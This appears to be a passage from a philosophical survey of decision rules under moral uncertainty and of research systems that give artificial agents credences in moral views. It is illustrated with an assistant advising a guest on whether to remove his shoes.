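| Expected choice-worthiness | 5.4 | 7.3 | 4.25 | Ask | Shoes on |
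| Borda scoring | −0.4 | 0.7 | −0.3 | Ask | Ask |
| Variance voting | −0.41 | 0.73 | −0.32 | Ask | Ask |

One alternative to the standard deviation is the philosopher Ted Lockhart's earlier proposal to give every view the same distance between its best and worst options. MacAskill and colleagues think this favours views that put almost every option at one extreme or the other. They imagine an agent with 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a utilitarianism whose scale runs down to ten billion lives of agony. If the two scales have equal length, a lie is as bad under the ban as those ten billion lives are under utilitarianism. Even at 1% credence, that is enough to forbid her from lying to a murderer to save her family.

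They base their own choice on the idea that views held with equal credence should have equal influence. A view that scores every option the same has no influence. If each view is plotted as a point, with one axis per option, its distance from the nearest such uniform view is proportional to the standard deviation of its scores. They measure influence by this distance, so equal influence means equal standard deviations. They reach the same result by asking how much a tiny increase in the agent's credence in a view would raise that view's score for the agent's choice.

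A drawback of equal influence is that it can magnify small differences. On the welfare view, little depends on what the guest does, yet variance voting scales up that view's scores so that one of its points counts for about five points on either of the other views. MacAskill and colleagues accept this only where no common unit exists. Where there is a common unit, they think a view on which little is at stake should have little effect.

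Both voting rules can also give different answers when the list of options changes. In a runaway-train case, under Borda scoring, the agent should flick a switch if there is one way to flick it, but do nothing if flicking it left and flicking it right count as separate options. MacAskill and colleagues fix this by giving each option a size, which is divided among its versions. A software agent would need a correction like this, since it could easily list "take off shoes now" and "take off shoes in a minute" separately.

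Removing an option can also change the choice among those that remain. In another of their cases, a manager should hire the third of three job candidates, but if the first withdraws, he should hire the second. They could avoid this by calculating scores over every conceivable option instead of only those available, but nobody could do that calculation. They tentatively accept the inconsistency.

### When an unlikely view takes over

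Now suppose the factor of 100 is real and, on the third view, a person's control over his own body matters so much that overriding it at the door is a hundred times worse than in the original scores. Variance voting is then the wrong method, because the strengths are comparable, and under expected choice-worthiness the guest should keep his shoes on. That would be true even if the assistant's credence in the third view were only 0.024, with the rest divided between the other two views in the same proportions as before. This is the problem of fanaticism, in which a view with very low credence determines what the agent does because the stakes are so high on that view.

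Maximizing expected choice-worthiness is even more problematic when some moral views treat acts as infinitely wrong. If an agent has any credence in a view on which lying is infinitely wrong, the expected choice-worthiness of lying is minus infinity, even if the lie would save ten lives. If it also has some credence in a view on which failing to save those lives is infinitely wrong, the expected choice-worthiness of not lying is minus infinity too, and the rule cannot rank the options.

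The philosopher Jacob Ross suggested either accepting such conclusions or refusing to give fanatical views any real credence. MacAskill and colleagues reject both suggestions. They point out that the same difficulty arises for factual uncertainty, as when someone gives a small probability to an infinitely good heaven, and that nobody has a fully satisfactory solution. They also suggest treating absolute prohibitions as rankings of options that don't measure how much worse one option is than another, so that Borda scoring can be applied to them. This stops fanatical views from overriding all the others, but someone who holds that a wrong is infinitely grave may reasonably complain that the ranking leaves out how grave it is, which is the main point of their view.

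*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) calls a rule *k*-fanatical if, whatever views and options an agent starts with, adding further views with a total credence of at most *k* could override the original views and dictate the final ranking. A rule is "Pascalian" if it is *k*-fanatical however small *k* is.

In one example, a firefighting robot has time to enter one of two rooms. The room on the right contains a collapsed person. The room on the left is equally likely to contain four people or nobody. The robot has 0.99 credence in a utilitarian view, under which left scores −1 and right −2, and 0.01 credence in a duty-based view, under which left scores −10,000 and right −1,000. The expected value is −100.99 for left and −11.98 for right, so the robot goes right, even though it is 99% confident in the view that favors left.

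They proved results for four rules:

- Maximising expected choice-worthiness is Pascalian.
- So is maximin, which chooses the option whose lowest score on any view is highest, and which ignores credences altogether.
- The trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest scores for each option, up to a share *k* of the agent's credence at each end, and averages the rest. Views with a total credence of *k* or less cannot take over, but views with slightly more can.
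- The highest median orders each option's scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at which half the credence has accumulated. It is not fanatical at any credence below one half.

If the third view's scores in the shoes table are multiplied by 100, the medians are 4 for shoes off, 8 for asking and 5 for shoes on, so choosing the option with the highest median means asking. The trimmed mean does less well. Trimming 30% from each end removes the third view's scores for every option, because they are always the highest or the lowest. This stops the fanatical view from dominating, but it also ignores a quarter of the assistant's credence, and shoes off then beats asking by 7.2 to 7.07.

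The median has a similar fault because it lets any view with a credence above one half decide the choice, whatever the stakes on the others, as Szabo and colleagues acknowledge. In the earlier case of 0.51 against 0.49, choosing the option with the highest median therefore runs the large risk of grave wrong, as the two simplest rules do. Szabo and colleagues suggest moderate trimming as a compromise but do not settle how much. They assume a common scale throughout and do not examine Borda scoring or variance voting.

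### The moral parliament

Another way to limit an unlikely view's influence is to give it a fixed amount of bargaining power. In *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) sketched a model in which each view has delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to the agent's credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the agent does what the parliament decides. Newberry and Ord (2021) developed the idea in more detail in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*.

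In their preferred version, the delegates believe that a lottery will settle each vote and that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. In fact, the option with the most votes wins. The deception gives even a large party a reason to compromise, and it is harmless because the delegates are imaginary.

In the shoes example, the parliament would have 40 delegates for custom, 35 for welfare and 25 for the guest's choice. If all of them voted for their favourite option, the custom delegates would expect 0.40 × 10 + 0.35 × 8 = 6.8 from the lottery, by their own scores. The welfare delegates would expect 4.95 and the guest's delegates 5.3. If they all agreed to vote for asking, the three groups would get 8, 6 and 8 respectively. Every group gains from the deal, and none has to compare its scores with another's. Multiplying all the scores of the guest's delegates by 100 would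 leave them with the same reason to agree.

Delegates can also trade across issues. In Bostrom's example, an agent with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in utilitarianism mostly serves its own interests but donates part of its income to reducing the risk of human extinction, because the utilitarian delegates concede everything else in exchange for the donations.

Newberry and Ord think the parliament finds compromises that maximising expected choice-worthiness misses. Suppose two moral views score one option 10 and 0, a second 0 and 10, and a third 4 and 4. Whatever the credences, one of the first two options has an expected value of at least 5, so an agent that maximises expected choice-worthiness never picks the third. Delegates might pick it to avoid a zero, but it is less clear that they should. At equal credences, they would be giving up an expected 5 for a certain 4, which makes sense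 only if avoiding the worst case deserves extra weight.

The model's main practical weakness is that nobody has fully specified the bargaining, and an assistant would need an exact procedure. When Newberry and Ord apply the model to a woman choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry, they can only say that the curry seems the most plausible outcome.

The parliament's majority preferences can also form a cycle. With three equally likely views, two thirds of the delegates may prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A, so the decision depends on which pair is put to a vote. Putting many decisions to the parliament at once reduces the problem, but a single bargain covering every decision in a lifetime would be impossible to work out. Newberry and Ord consider a problem like this almost unavoidable for any approach that resists fanaticism.

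### Do an agent's moral beliefs matter at all?

All these rules assume that what an agent ought to do depends partly on its moral credences. Some philosophers deny this. They would say that if custom does bind, the guest ought to take off his shoes, whatever the assistant's doubts. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, defends hedging by arguing that what it is rational for people to do depends on their beliefs about how good their options are. On this account, the assistant may give rational advice even if it is mistaken about custom.

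MacAskill and colleagues support a similar distinction with the case of Susan, a doctor who has one vial of medicine and two dying patients, a woman and a chimpanzee. Giving it all to the woman would restore her to half of full health, and giving it all to the chimpanzee would cure it completely. If Susan divides the medicine, each will survive at slightly less than half of full health. She thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's. Dividing the medicine is slightly wrong on both views, but giving it all to either patient risks a very serious wrong. It seems plausible that Susan ought to divide it, and if so, some sense of "ought" must take her uncertainty into account.

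The philosopher Brian Weatherson objects that good people care about their patients or their hosts, whereas someone who reasons like Susan seems to care about avoiding wrongdoing as such, which he regards as a kind of fetish. MacAskill and colleagues answer that a decent person cares about both. Someone who came to believe an act was wrong and felt no pull to change course would be missing something. The objection has even less force against an assistant, because it criticises a person's motives, and the guest wants good advice whatever produces it.

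Weatherson also uses an example about self-interest. Bob knows that the paintings in a gallery are beautiful and that he won't enjoy them. He thinks it unlikely, but possible, that seeing beauty is good for him anyway. Weatherson thinks Bob makes no mistake if he walks straight home. MacAskill and colleagues suspect that people agree with Weatherson only because visiting the gallery takes time. If Bob had two equally long and easy routes home, and one went past beautiful buildings, it would make sense for him to take that one.

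I find these replies persuasive, but they show only that an agent needs some way to take its doubts into account.

The cases of Susan and Bob fit several of the rules above. The least disputed principle is that one should not choose an option when another is at least as good on every view and better on some. This does not help the guest, because each of his options is worse than another on at least one view.

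### Small questions of manners

Philosophers designed these rules mainly for conflicts between whole moral theories, over matters such as killing, lying and global poverty. MacAskill and colleagues allow a "theory" to be a single moral consideration, so "custom binds" qualifies, but scoring options under it is harder. In Susan's case the numbers come from the patients' health, but the assistant has no comparable basis for giving asking an 8. Borda scoring is easier because the assistant only has to rank asking between the other two options.

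Most doubts about manners are partly factual, and the rules for choosing differ in how well they handle a mixture of moral and factual doubt. Suppose the assistant isn't sure the household has a shoes-off rule, and still has the credences it reached when the guest saw the row of shoes: 0.46 for shoes off, 0.50 for the guest's choice and 0.04 for shoes on. If guests may choose, every option scores 10 under "custom binds". If the host wants shoes on, shoes off scores 0, asking 8 and shoes on 10. Averaged over the three possibilities, the scores under "custom binds" are 9.6 for shoes off, 9.0 for asking and 5.4 for shoes on. The gap between best and worst has shrunk from 10 points to 4.2, as it should, because there may be no rule to break.

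With the other views' scores unchanged, the expected values are 5.24 for taking one's shoes off, 7.7 for asking and 6.41 for keeping them on. Asking still scores highest, but keeping them on is now better than taking them off. Variance voting, applied to the averaged scores, widens the gap again, giving totals of −0.43, 0.76 and −0.33, almost the same as when the rule was certain. An assistant that used it this way would give custom nearly full influence even when there was probably no custom to follow. Tarsney raised a related problem with averaging over the facts first, and MacAskill and colleagues tentatively propose handling factual and moral uncertainty in a single step.

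Low stakes make an agent more vulnerable to fanaticism, because one view can more easily determine the choice when the others count little as being at stake. An agent with a little credence in every rule anyone has ever asserted might also seem bound to obey them all, since obeying a rule is never wrong and disobeying it might be.

MacAskill and colleagues discuss the same argument applied to charity. Nobody thinks it wrong to give a large part of one's income to the poor, and the philosopher Peter Singer may be right that it is wrong not to. They answer that people also have reasons to spend money on themselves and their families, so the conclusion depends on how likely and how strong each consideration is. In the shoes example, the corresponding reasons are the guest's own comfort and freedom, and an assistant that left them out of its table would always recommend compliance.

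Newberry and Ord would convene their parliament only for decisions with "non-trivial moral stakes", which would exclude most questions about shoes. For many of these questions the choice of rule matters little anyway, because asking is nearly as good as the best option on every view. (What an agent should do while the rule is still in doubt, including when a question is worth the bother, is a separate problem.)

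The choice of rule matters more when the guest cannot ask. Suppose the host is upstairs putting a child to bed, so the only options are shoes off and shoes on. Expected choice-worthiness favours shoes off, by 5.4 to 4.25, because custom has ten points at stake and the welfare view has only one. Following the most likely view also favours shoes off. Borda scoring, variance voting and choosing the option most likely to be best all favour shoes on, because with two options each of these rules picks the one with more total credence behind it, and shoes on has 0.60 to 0.40 for shoes off. The assistant's advice therefore depends on whether it trusts the claim that ten points on one view outweigh one point on another.

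## What happened when artificial agents were given credences in moral views?

In 2017 Kyle Bogosian argued that designers should make intelligent machines uncertain about morality instead of building one moral theory into them. Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, report two of his reasons. The first is that engineers, policymakers and philosophers will find it hard to cooperate if they must first agree on a theory, and their project may turn into an ideological fight. The second is that, with disagreement this wide, whichever theory they pick is probably wrong. The second reason is incomplete, because a mixture of theories can be wrong too. For example, dividing the medicine between Susan's two patients was slightly wrong on both of her views. The argument works only if it matters how badly wrong a machine might be, as well as how often.

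Bogosian's procedure combines rules from the previous section. The machine adds up scores from views that share a unit, gives Borda scores to views that only rank the options, divides each set of scores by its standard deviation and weights the results by credence. He wanted to calculate the standard deviation over a broad set of representative actions, not just those available at the moment. A view on which little is at stake tonight would then have little influence on the decision, which avoids the main fault of variance voting at the door. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) note in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* that he offered no concrete algorithms or experiments, and they set out to supply both.

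### Learning agents and runaway trolleys

Ecoffet and Lehman trained an agent by reinforcement learning, using scores from moral views in place of the usual reward. The agent moved around a small grid while a trolley rolled towards a group of 1 to 10 people. It could divert the trolley into a single bystander by standing on a switch at the right moment. Under a utilitarian view, the agent lost a point for each person harmed. Under a duty-based view, it lost a point only if it caused the harm, so diverting the trolley scored −1 and doing nothing scored 0.

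Adding up the scores, weighted by credence, was a problem because they had no common unit. Making the duty-based scores ten times larger often changed the agent's choice.

Ecoffet and Lehman therefore tried two voting methods. In one, Nash voting, a separate neural network for each view has a budget of votes and learns to cast them for or against actions to that view's advantage. The agent weights the votes by credence and takes the action with the highest total. When there was only one decision, each network cast all its votes for the action that its view rated highest, so the view with more credence won no matter how many people were on the track. When there were two trolley decisions in a row and the stakes of the second were unknown, the networks learned to save some votes if the first decision mattered less.

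Nash voting also failed to find compromises. In another version of the task, the agent had three options:

| View | Push a large man onto the track | Divert the trolley into two people | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Duty-based | −4 | −1 | 0 |

With ten people on the track, diverting the trolley is close to the best option on both views, but apart from small artefacts, the agent never chose it. The agent did sometimes divert the trolley when the networks were trained without information about which rival view they would face, which suggests that tactical voting was part of the problem. Training was also often unstable, and some tasks may have no stable outcome.

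Variance voting prevents tactical voting by calculating the votes directly from each view's scores. Agents using it did compromise, and they diverted the trolley more readily as X rose. In the door case, variance voting with two options followed the larger credence. The result differed here because Ecoffet and Lehman averaged each view's spread over all the situations the agent met, so a trolley heading for ten people counted for more than one heading for two. This method is close to Bogosian's proposal, and it suggests that an assistant should measure the spread over many evenings rather than one.

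Variance voting failed when the researchers added a "doomsday" action that both views condemned, valued at −300 under the utilitarian view and −10 under the duty-based one. The agent never took this action, but adding it often made the agent do nothing instead of diverting the trolley. A simplified calculation, with a single decision and X spread evenly from 1 to 10, shows why. The new action widens the utilitarian spread from about 2.6 to 140, but the duty-based spread only from 0.5 to 4.5. With ten people on the track, the utilitarian credence needed to divert the trolley therefore rises from 0.37 to 0.78. Deleting actions that every view rejects would solve this case, but the problem would return if the agent gave any credence, however small, to a third view that favored doomsday. Nash voting did not have this problem.

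They also considered picking a view at random, with chances equal to the credences. But an agent that did this at every step would eventually press any button that some view favoured, even a view with a credence of 0.001.

When the agent had to take several actions in sequence, it could fail in a way that cannot arise in the philosophers' one-off choices. In one task, it had to lie to a guard before it could push the large man. When trained with Q-learning, a standard learning method, it often lied and then did not push, which is worse than doing nothing on the duty-based view and no better on the utilitarian one. Q-learning calculated the utilitarian value of lying as if the utilitarian view would also control the next step, even though that view would lose the next vote. A guest with the same fault might invent a sore foot as an excuse for keeping his shoes on, and then take them off anyway.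 Ecoffet and Lehman largely fixed this by making the agent learn from the action it would actually take next.

The researchers did not recommend one method over the others. A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow implies that any deterministic voting rule will sometimes violate a unanimous preference or let irrelevant options affect the result, unless it lets one view dictate every result. They therefore expect designers to choose which fault to accept. Their evidence shows that the faults occur, but not how often they would matter outside a grid world. Each plot came from a single training run, and where training was unstable, the researchers picked the plot that looked most representative.

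### Credence as a share of the population

Ecoffet and Lehman left designers to set the credences, from their own beliefs or from a survey. Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021), in *Computer Says I Don't Know*, redefined credence in a moral theory as the share of the population that holds it, and estimated those shares from the choices people made in a survey.

The data came from 99 Dutch car commuters, who each accepted or rejected 16 transport policies. The policies raised or lowered vehicle tax by 300 euros a year, commuting time by 20 minutes a day, serious injuries by 100 a year and deaths by five a year. The researchers used a statistical model that sorts people into groups with similar preferences and estimates how much weight each group gives to each consequence. They treated each group's weights as representing a moral theory. About 14% of the commuters cared mainly about tax, 65%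 wanted improvements on everything, especially injuries, and 22% cared most about travel time. The usual statistical criterion favoured at least four groups, but the researchers used three because more would have been hard to interpret.

They then compared two imaginary AI systems that choose policies for a society. The first used a single set of weights for everybody, and the second scored each policy for all three groups and averaged the scores by group size. The systems ranked the 16 original policies in the same order, but disagreed about 85 (1.7%) of 5,000 randomly generated pairs of policies. In one of those 85 pairs, the first system chose a policy that saved time but increased deaths, while the second chose a safer, slower one.

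Martinho and colleagues call the first system morally certain and the second morally uncertain, and they generally prefer the second. But the second behaves exactly like a morally certain system with slightly different weights. Each group's score is a weighted sum of the same four consequences, plus a constant, so averaging the three scores is the same as using one set of averaged weights. The averaged weight on tax, for example, is 0.14 × −2.56 + 0.65 × −0.967 + 0.22 × −1.02, or about −1.21. The groups would matter more under a rule that did not average their scores, such as choosing the option with the highest median score.

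The weights are also not in comparable units across groups, because the model assumes the same amount of random noise in every group's choices. A group whose members answer more consistently therefore gets larger weights, and so more influence, even though consistency is not a sign that more is morally at stake.

The share of people who hold a view measures support for it, which may differ from the probability that the view is right. The two can match when the doubt is about a fact, as they did when the assistant took its starting credences about the host from a poll. But 65% of commuters wanting improvements on everything does not make their weights 65% likely to be morally correct.

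Support for a moral view can be evidence that it is right, but the share of people who support it is usually the wrong number to use as its probability. Suppose two views start out equally likely, and 99 people judge between them independently, each with a 55% chance of being right. If they split 65 to 34, the odds in favour of the majority's view are (0.55/0.45)³¹, or about 500 to 1, which gives it a probability of 0.998, not 0.66. If the people had copied their opinions from one another or shared a prejudice, the split would be much weaker evidence. A designer who wants to represent people rather than find the right answer may still use shares, but must then decide whose views to count.

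### Three theories judging ordinary actions

Takeshita and colleagues also based credences on support, in their case among philosophers. In a survey they cite, 32% favoured consequentialism, 31% deontology and 37% virtue ethics, so they gave the three theories equal credence. Of the systems described here, theirs came closest to everyday conduct. The others dealt with matters such as trolley problems, road deaths and stolen medicine.

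They trained three copies of a language model, each on judgments collected for one theory, and combined the outputs using a version of Bogosian's procedure. The utilitarian copy scored how good a situation was, and the deontological copy estimated the probability that an action was permissible. The virtue ethics copy picked the word that best fitted the action from a list of 695 character traits, and a sentiment dictionary gave the score for that word. They found it too hard to choose the representative set of actions that Bogosian's procedure calls for, so they measured the spread of scores over only the available actions.

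The three copies matched people's common-sense labels for short descriptions of conduct 76.5%, 71.5% and 77.1% of the time, and 82.3% when combined. We can learn little about moral uncertainty from this gain. Averaging imperfect classifiers tends to improve accuracy because their mistakes partly cancel, whether they represent rival theories or are three attempts at the same one. Agreement with common sense is also an awkward measure of success for a project that began from the worry that common sense may be mistaken.

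The training data did not represent the theories very well either. For the utilitarian part, crowdworkers had rated only the well-being of the person described, whereas utilitarianism counts everyone affected. A guest who enjoys keeping his muddy boots on could score well because the crowdworkers had not rated the host's well-being.

Takeshita and colleagues also asked three doctoral students in philosophy to compare the combined system with Delphi, a model trained on many everyday moral judgments. The students agreed with the combined system on 14 of 16 pairs of actions and with Delphi on 13, too small a difference to be meaningful. All three thought that neither system would help an expert in ethics, and two thought that neither would help anyone else, because neither gave reasons. The researchers had hoped that showing the three theories' separate scores would serve as an explanation,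 but a low virtue score for keeping one's shoes on in someone's home, for example, would not explain to a guest what is wrong with it.

### Planning with ranked theories

Being polite often takes several steps, as when a guest asks for an exception to a rule about shoes, waits for an answer and then decides whether to take them off. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner for sequences of actions with uncertain results. The planner ranks moral theories instead of giving them credences. Higher-ranked theories take priority, and equal rank represents uncertainty between theories.

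The planner uses hypothetical retrospection, a method proposed by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. The researchers behind the planner had earlier applied it to single actions in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023). The method imagines looking back on a decision from each of its possible outcomes. Suppose a company can either make a beauty product or research a drug with a 50% chance of saving lives. If it makes the beauty product, it will have reason to regret the missed chance. If it researches the drug and fails, it will have no reason for regret, because the risk was worth taking at the time. An outcome therefore counts against a plan only when another plan could have turned out better and had better prospects from the start. For every theory, the planner adds up the probabilities of such outcomes and chooses the plan with the lowest total.

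The test case is a diabetic called Hal, who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. His next delivery is 200 minutes away, and he has a 0.6 chance of dying in every ten minutes he goes without. Carla's chance is 0.1 if he takes hers. When the planner ranked Hal's welfare and Carla's equally, Hal stole the insulin, with a total of 0.109. The total was above zero probably because Hal might die anyway. Adding an equally ranked ban on stealing raised the total to 0.237 but did not change the plan. When Carla's welfare ranked first, no risk to her was acceptable, so Hal had to stay at home, where he would almost certainly die.

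Ranking theories spares a designer from inventing precise credences, but as that last result shows, a theory ranked even slightly higher overrides the others completely, however small its stakes. An assistant that ranked custom above comfort would make a guest walk barefoot across a freezing floor. Ranking theories equally creates a different problem. Each theory adds its own regrets to the total, so splitting one theory into two identical versions doubles its influence.

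Kolker and colleagues also gave the planner a budget for the cost of acting morally. Without one, a system that managed a firm's investments might donate to charity until the firm went bankrupt. The planner solved the insulin problem in less than a tenth of a second on a laptop, but the researchers expect computing time to grow exponentially with the size of the problem and recommend the planner only for small problems.

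### Should credence depend on the action?

All the systems that used credences kept each view's credence the same for every action under consideration. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that this is a mistake. They start from credences that represent shares of the population, and point out that people usually express their moral preferences about simplified cases in which the consequences are known, while a robot at work seldom knows the consequences of its actions.

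Their example is again a firefighting robot with time for only one of two rooms, this time in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. The left room contains scarce insulin that could save many diabetics if the blockade continues, and the right room contains an unconscious patient. The robot predicts that the blockade will continue, so the utilitarian view favours the left room. But the robot made this prediction in a hurry, and with more time it would have found that the blockade was likely to end soon. A duty to rescue anyone in immediate danger does not depend on such a prediction. They conclude that the robot should rely less on the utilitarian view when it assesses the left room, where the prediction matters, but not when it assesses the right one.

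Lack of time is only one of the circumstances they list:

- When distant consequences are uncertain, the agent should give less credence to views that depend on predicting them.
- New situations weaken views based on rules. A ban on vehicles in a park was not written with ambulances in mind.
- An extra option can turn a duty into something beyond duty. If a self-driving car can scrape along a tunnel wall instead of crashing into it, people may no longer think it must sacrifice its passenger.

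For each action, the robot multiplies its credence in each view by a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how well the view works in the circumstances, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If it starts with 0.6 in the utilitarian view and 0.4 in the duty-based one, and multiplies only the utilitarian credence by 0.1 for the left room, it gets 0.06 and 0.4, which rescale to 0.13 and 0.87. For the right room, the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4. A more cautious version takes the smaller of the credence and that number instead of multiplying them, which gives 0.2 and 0.8 for the left room after rescaling.

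Under the utilitarian view, the left room scores 1 and the right room 0. Under the duty-based view, the left room scores 0 and the right room 3. With the cautious version, the left room totals 0.2 and the right room 1.2, so the robot saves the patient. It would have done so anyway, since the totals with unadjusted credences are 0.6 and 1.2. The example explains the method but does not show that it improves a decision.

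The method can also go against every view at once. The weak Pareto principle requires that if every view prefers one option to another, the overall ranking must do so too. Suppose two views score option *a* at 10 and 2 and option *b* at 9 and 1, so both prefer *a*. If the circumstances lead to credences of 0.2 and 0.8 for *a*, but 0.8 and 0.2 for *b*, the totals are:

- for *a*, 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6
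- for *b*, 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 1 = 7.4

Option *b* wins easily because its total depends mostly on the view that scores both options high, while the total for *a* depends mostly on the view that scores both low. Szabo and Modgil prove that this can happen with both of their ways of adjusting credences when the agent maximises expected choice-worthiness. The proof covers any adjustment method that can produce every possible set of credences, combined with any rule under which *a* can win whenever one view scores *a* higher than another view scores *b*.

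They consider this acceptable and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. They give the well-known example of the University of California, Berkeley, where women had a higher admission rate than men in each department but a lower one overall, because more of them applied to departments that rejected most applicants.

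The arithmetic is the same, since both cases compare averages that use different weights. But this does not show that the agent should follow the total. To find out whether Berkeley's departments favoured men, we would look at each department, because the overall rate also depends on where applicants chose to apply. By the same reasoning, the agent should compare the options under each view. Option *a* is better whichever of the two views is right, so choosing *b* is a mistake.

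A better defence is that the views' agreement may be worthless if they rest on the same hurried prediction. In the paper's example of a Pareto violation, the left room scores 1 and the right room 0 on an act-utilitarian view. They score 4 and 3 on a second view, which uses rules where it has them and predicted consequences otherwise. The left room scores higher on both views, but only because the robot assumed that the blockade will continue. After adjustment, the right room wins by 2.61 to 2.2.

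The robot could allow for its doubt about the blockade without changing its credences in the moral views. Suppose it thinks the blockade is equally likely to continue or end, and that the insulin is worth nothing if it ends. The scores for the left room fall to 0.5 and 2. The right room now scores higher on the second view, so the views no longer agree, and with the original credences of 0.6 and 0.4 the right room wins by 1.2 to 1.1. The robot saves the patient without overriding a ranking that both views share. This method requires a probability that the blockade will end, which a robot short of time may not have, but a discount of 0.1 also needs some basis.

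It is also odd to call the adjusted numbers credences. Lowering the credence in one view raises the credence in the other, so a shortage of time makes the duty-based view more "probable". But being in a hurry is not evidence that duties matter more than consequences, and it doesn't change anyone's mind about them. The adjusted number measures how far the robot should rely on a view's assessment of a particular action, not whether the view is true or how much support it has. That may still be useful, since an assistant could reasonably trust its knowledge of house rules more than its guesses about how embarrassed a guest will feel.

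Szabo and Modgil have proved theorems about their method but have not tested it in a working robot. They also sketch a more ordinary use, in which a personal assistant helps a woman choose between holidays in Malaga and Lanzarote. She favours Malaga because of carbon emissions. The assistant reminds her that she usually insists on good-value hotels, which favours Lanzarote, and she answers that hotels matter less this time because she will spend little time in hers. In a conversation like this, the person supplies the adjustment and the reason for it, so the assistant does not have to guess either.

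### When does a trained agent's conduct count as moral?

An agent may do the right thing for reasons unrelated to morality. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, ask what would justify calling a reward-trained agent's conduct moral. They answer that the agent needs a reward function for morality, separate from the one for its other goals. Its conduct is moral to the extent that it follows a policy that scores highest on the moral function. Without such a function, they say, there is no standard for calling an action morally right or wrong.

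They apply this test to three earlier systems. One plays a version of the video game Pac-Man and learned from demonstrations not to eat ghosts. They see no principled basis for calling its restraint moral, because the rewards it learned mixed the penalty for eating ghosts with ordinary points for playing well. An assistant that learned from a single score for both good manners and the guest's convenience would have the same problem. If it told the guest to take off his shoes, nobody could tell from the score whether it did so for the sake of manners or convenience.

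Another system learns several values in a fixed order of priority. Knoks and Slavkovik like that the values are separate, but object that their order never changes with the situation. For example, keeping a promise to meet a friend matters less than saving a drowning child, but it may matter more than some other benefit to a child. They also object that one of the values, the agent's own achievement, is not a moral value.

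The third, "Cake or Death" by Abel and colleagues (2016), involves an agent that does not know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill three people. It can ask before it acts. Baking earns 1 if baking is ethical, and killing earns 3 if killing is. If both are equally likely and a wrong choice earns nothing, the expected reward is 2 for asking first, 1.5 for killing at once and 0.5 for baking at once. The agent learned to ask, which Abel and colleagues considered sensible. But an agent that could not ask would kill, because the designers gave killing the larger reward.

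Knoks and Slavkovik accept that this system has a moral reward function, and therefore a standard for judging its conduct, but they find the moral theory behind it very odd. If the answer is "kill", killing is the morally best act by that standard. Their test can therefore show that an agent acts morally by the designers' standard, but not that the standard is good.

The test is also harder to apply to agents with credences in several views, because they have several moral functions. In Ecoffet and Lehman's three-option task, diverting the trolley into two people was not the best act under either view, but it was the compromise the researchers hoped for. To call this act moral, a designer has to treat the credence-weighted total as the moral standard, and that total depends on the voting method and the source of the credences.

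## How can an agent learn a probability for each rule?

An assistant advising a guest about shoes mostly needs to know whether the household has a rule about them. It can estimate the probability that the rule exists without assigning one to any moral theory. Updating that probability as it sees how people behave reduces its norm uncertainty but not its moral uncertainty.

### Watching other visitors

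Suppose the assistant starts with a probability of 0.5 that the household has a shoes-off rule. If it does, visitors take off their shoes 90% of the time. If it doesn't, they take them off 30% of the time anyway, out of habit or for comfort. (These figures are invented.)

The calculation is easiest with odds, meaning the probability that the rule exists divided by the probability that it doesn't. The odds start at 1. For each visitor, the agent applies Bayes' theorem by multiplying the odds by the probability of that visitor's conduct if the rule exists, divided by its probability if the rule doesn't exist. A visitor who takes off their shoes multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.3 = 3. A visitor who keeps them on multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.7 = 1/7.

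After two visitors have taken off their shoes, the odds are 9 to 1, or a probability of 0.90. If a third keeps them on, the odds fall to 9 to 7 and the probability to about 0.56. One visitor who breaks the pattern cancels nearly two who follow it, because in this example few people ignore a rule but many take off their shoes even when there is no rule.

The host's reaction is evidence too. Suppose the host then asks the third visitor to take off their shoes. If 80% of hosts with a rule would ask this, compared with 5% of hosts without one, the odds that this host has a rule rise sixteenfold, and the probability rises to 0.95.

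People seem to reason in roughly this way. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, told 200 Americans about a diner who left a tray on the table and an onlooker who might ask the diner to return it. Participants thought a tray-returning norm less likely after the diner left the tray, and more likely again if the onlooker spoke up. They reacted similarly to a story about littering. Models in which both a shared norm and personal desires cause behaviour matched the average answers well, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.98. A model without desires did much worse, with correlations of 0.38 for trays and 0.46 for litter. But many participants were sure of the norm before anybody had done anything, so the study is better evidence of how people lose confidence in a familiar norm than of how they discover a new one.

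### Searching among many possible rules

An assistant in an unfamiliar house doesn't know which rule to test. In *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (2016), Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues gave a software agent a long list of candidate rules. The agent calculated the odds of each rule against the hypothesis that there were no norms. They used odds because several rules can hold at once, so the probabilities need not add up to 1.

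The agent watched others travel through a network of 35 points. A rule might forbid a point, or require travellers who reach one point to go to another next. Seven of the 1,932 candidate rules were real.

The agent learned from the routes that travellers chose. Suppose four routes lead to a traveller's goal and a candidate rule forbids one of them. If travellers obey the rules 99% of the time, as in the main experiments, seeing someone take a permitted route raises the odds of the rule by only a third, but seeing someone take the forbidden route divides those odds by 100.

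The agent also learned from sanctions, which are visible signs of disapproval. Cranefield and colleagues assumed that others notice 99% of violations and sanction 99% of those they notice, and that each step has a 1% chance of drawing a punishment unrelated to any norm. On these figures, if a sanction follows a step that a candidate norm forbids, that norm's odds rise by a factor of 98. If nobody reacts, the odds fall by a factor of 50.

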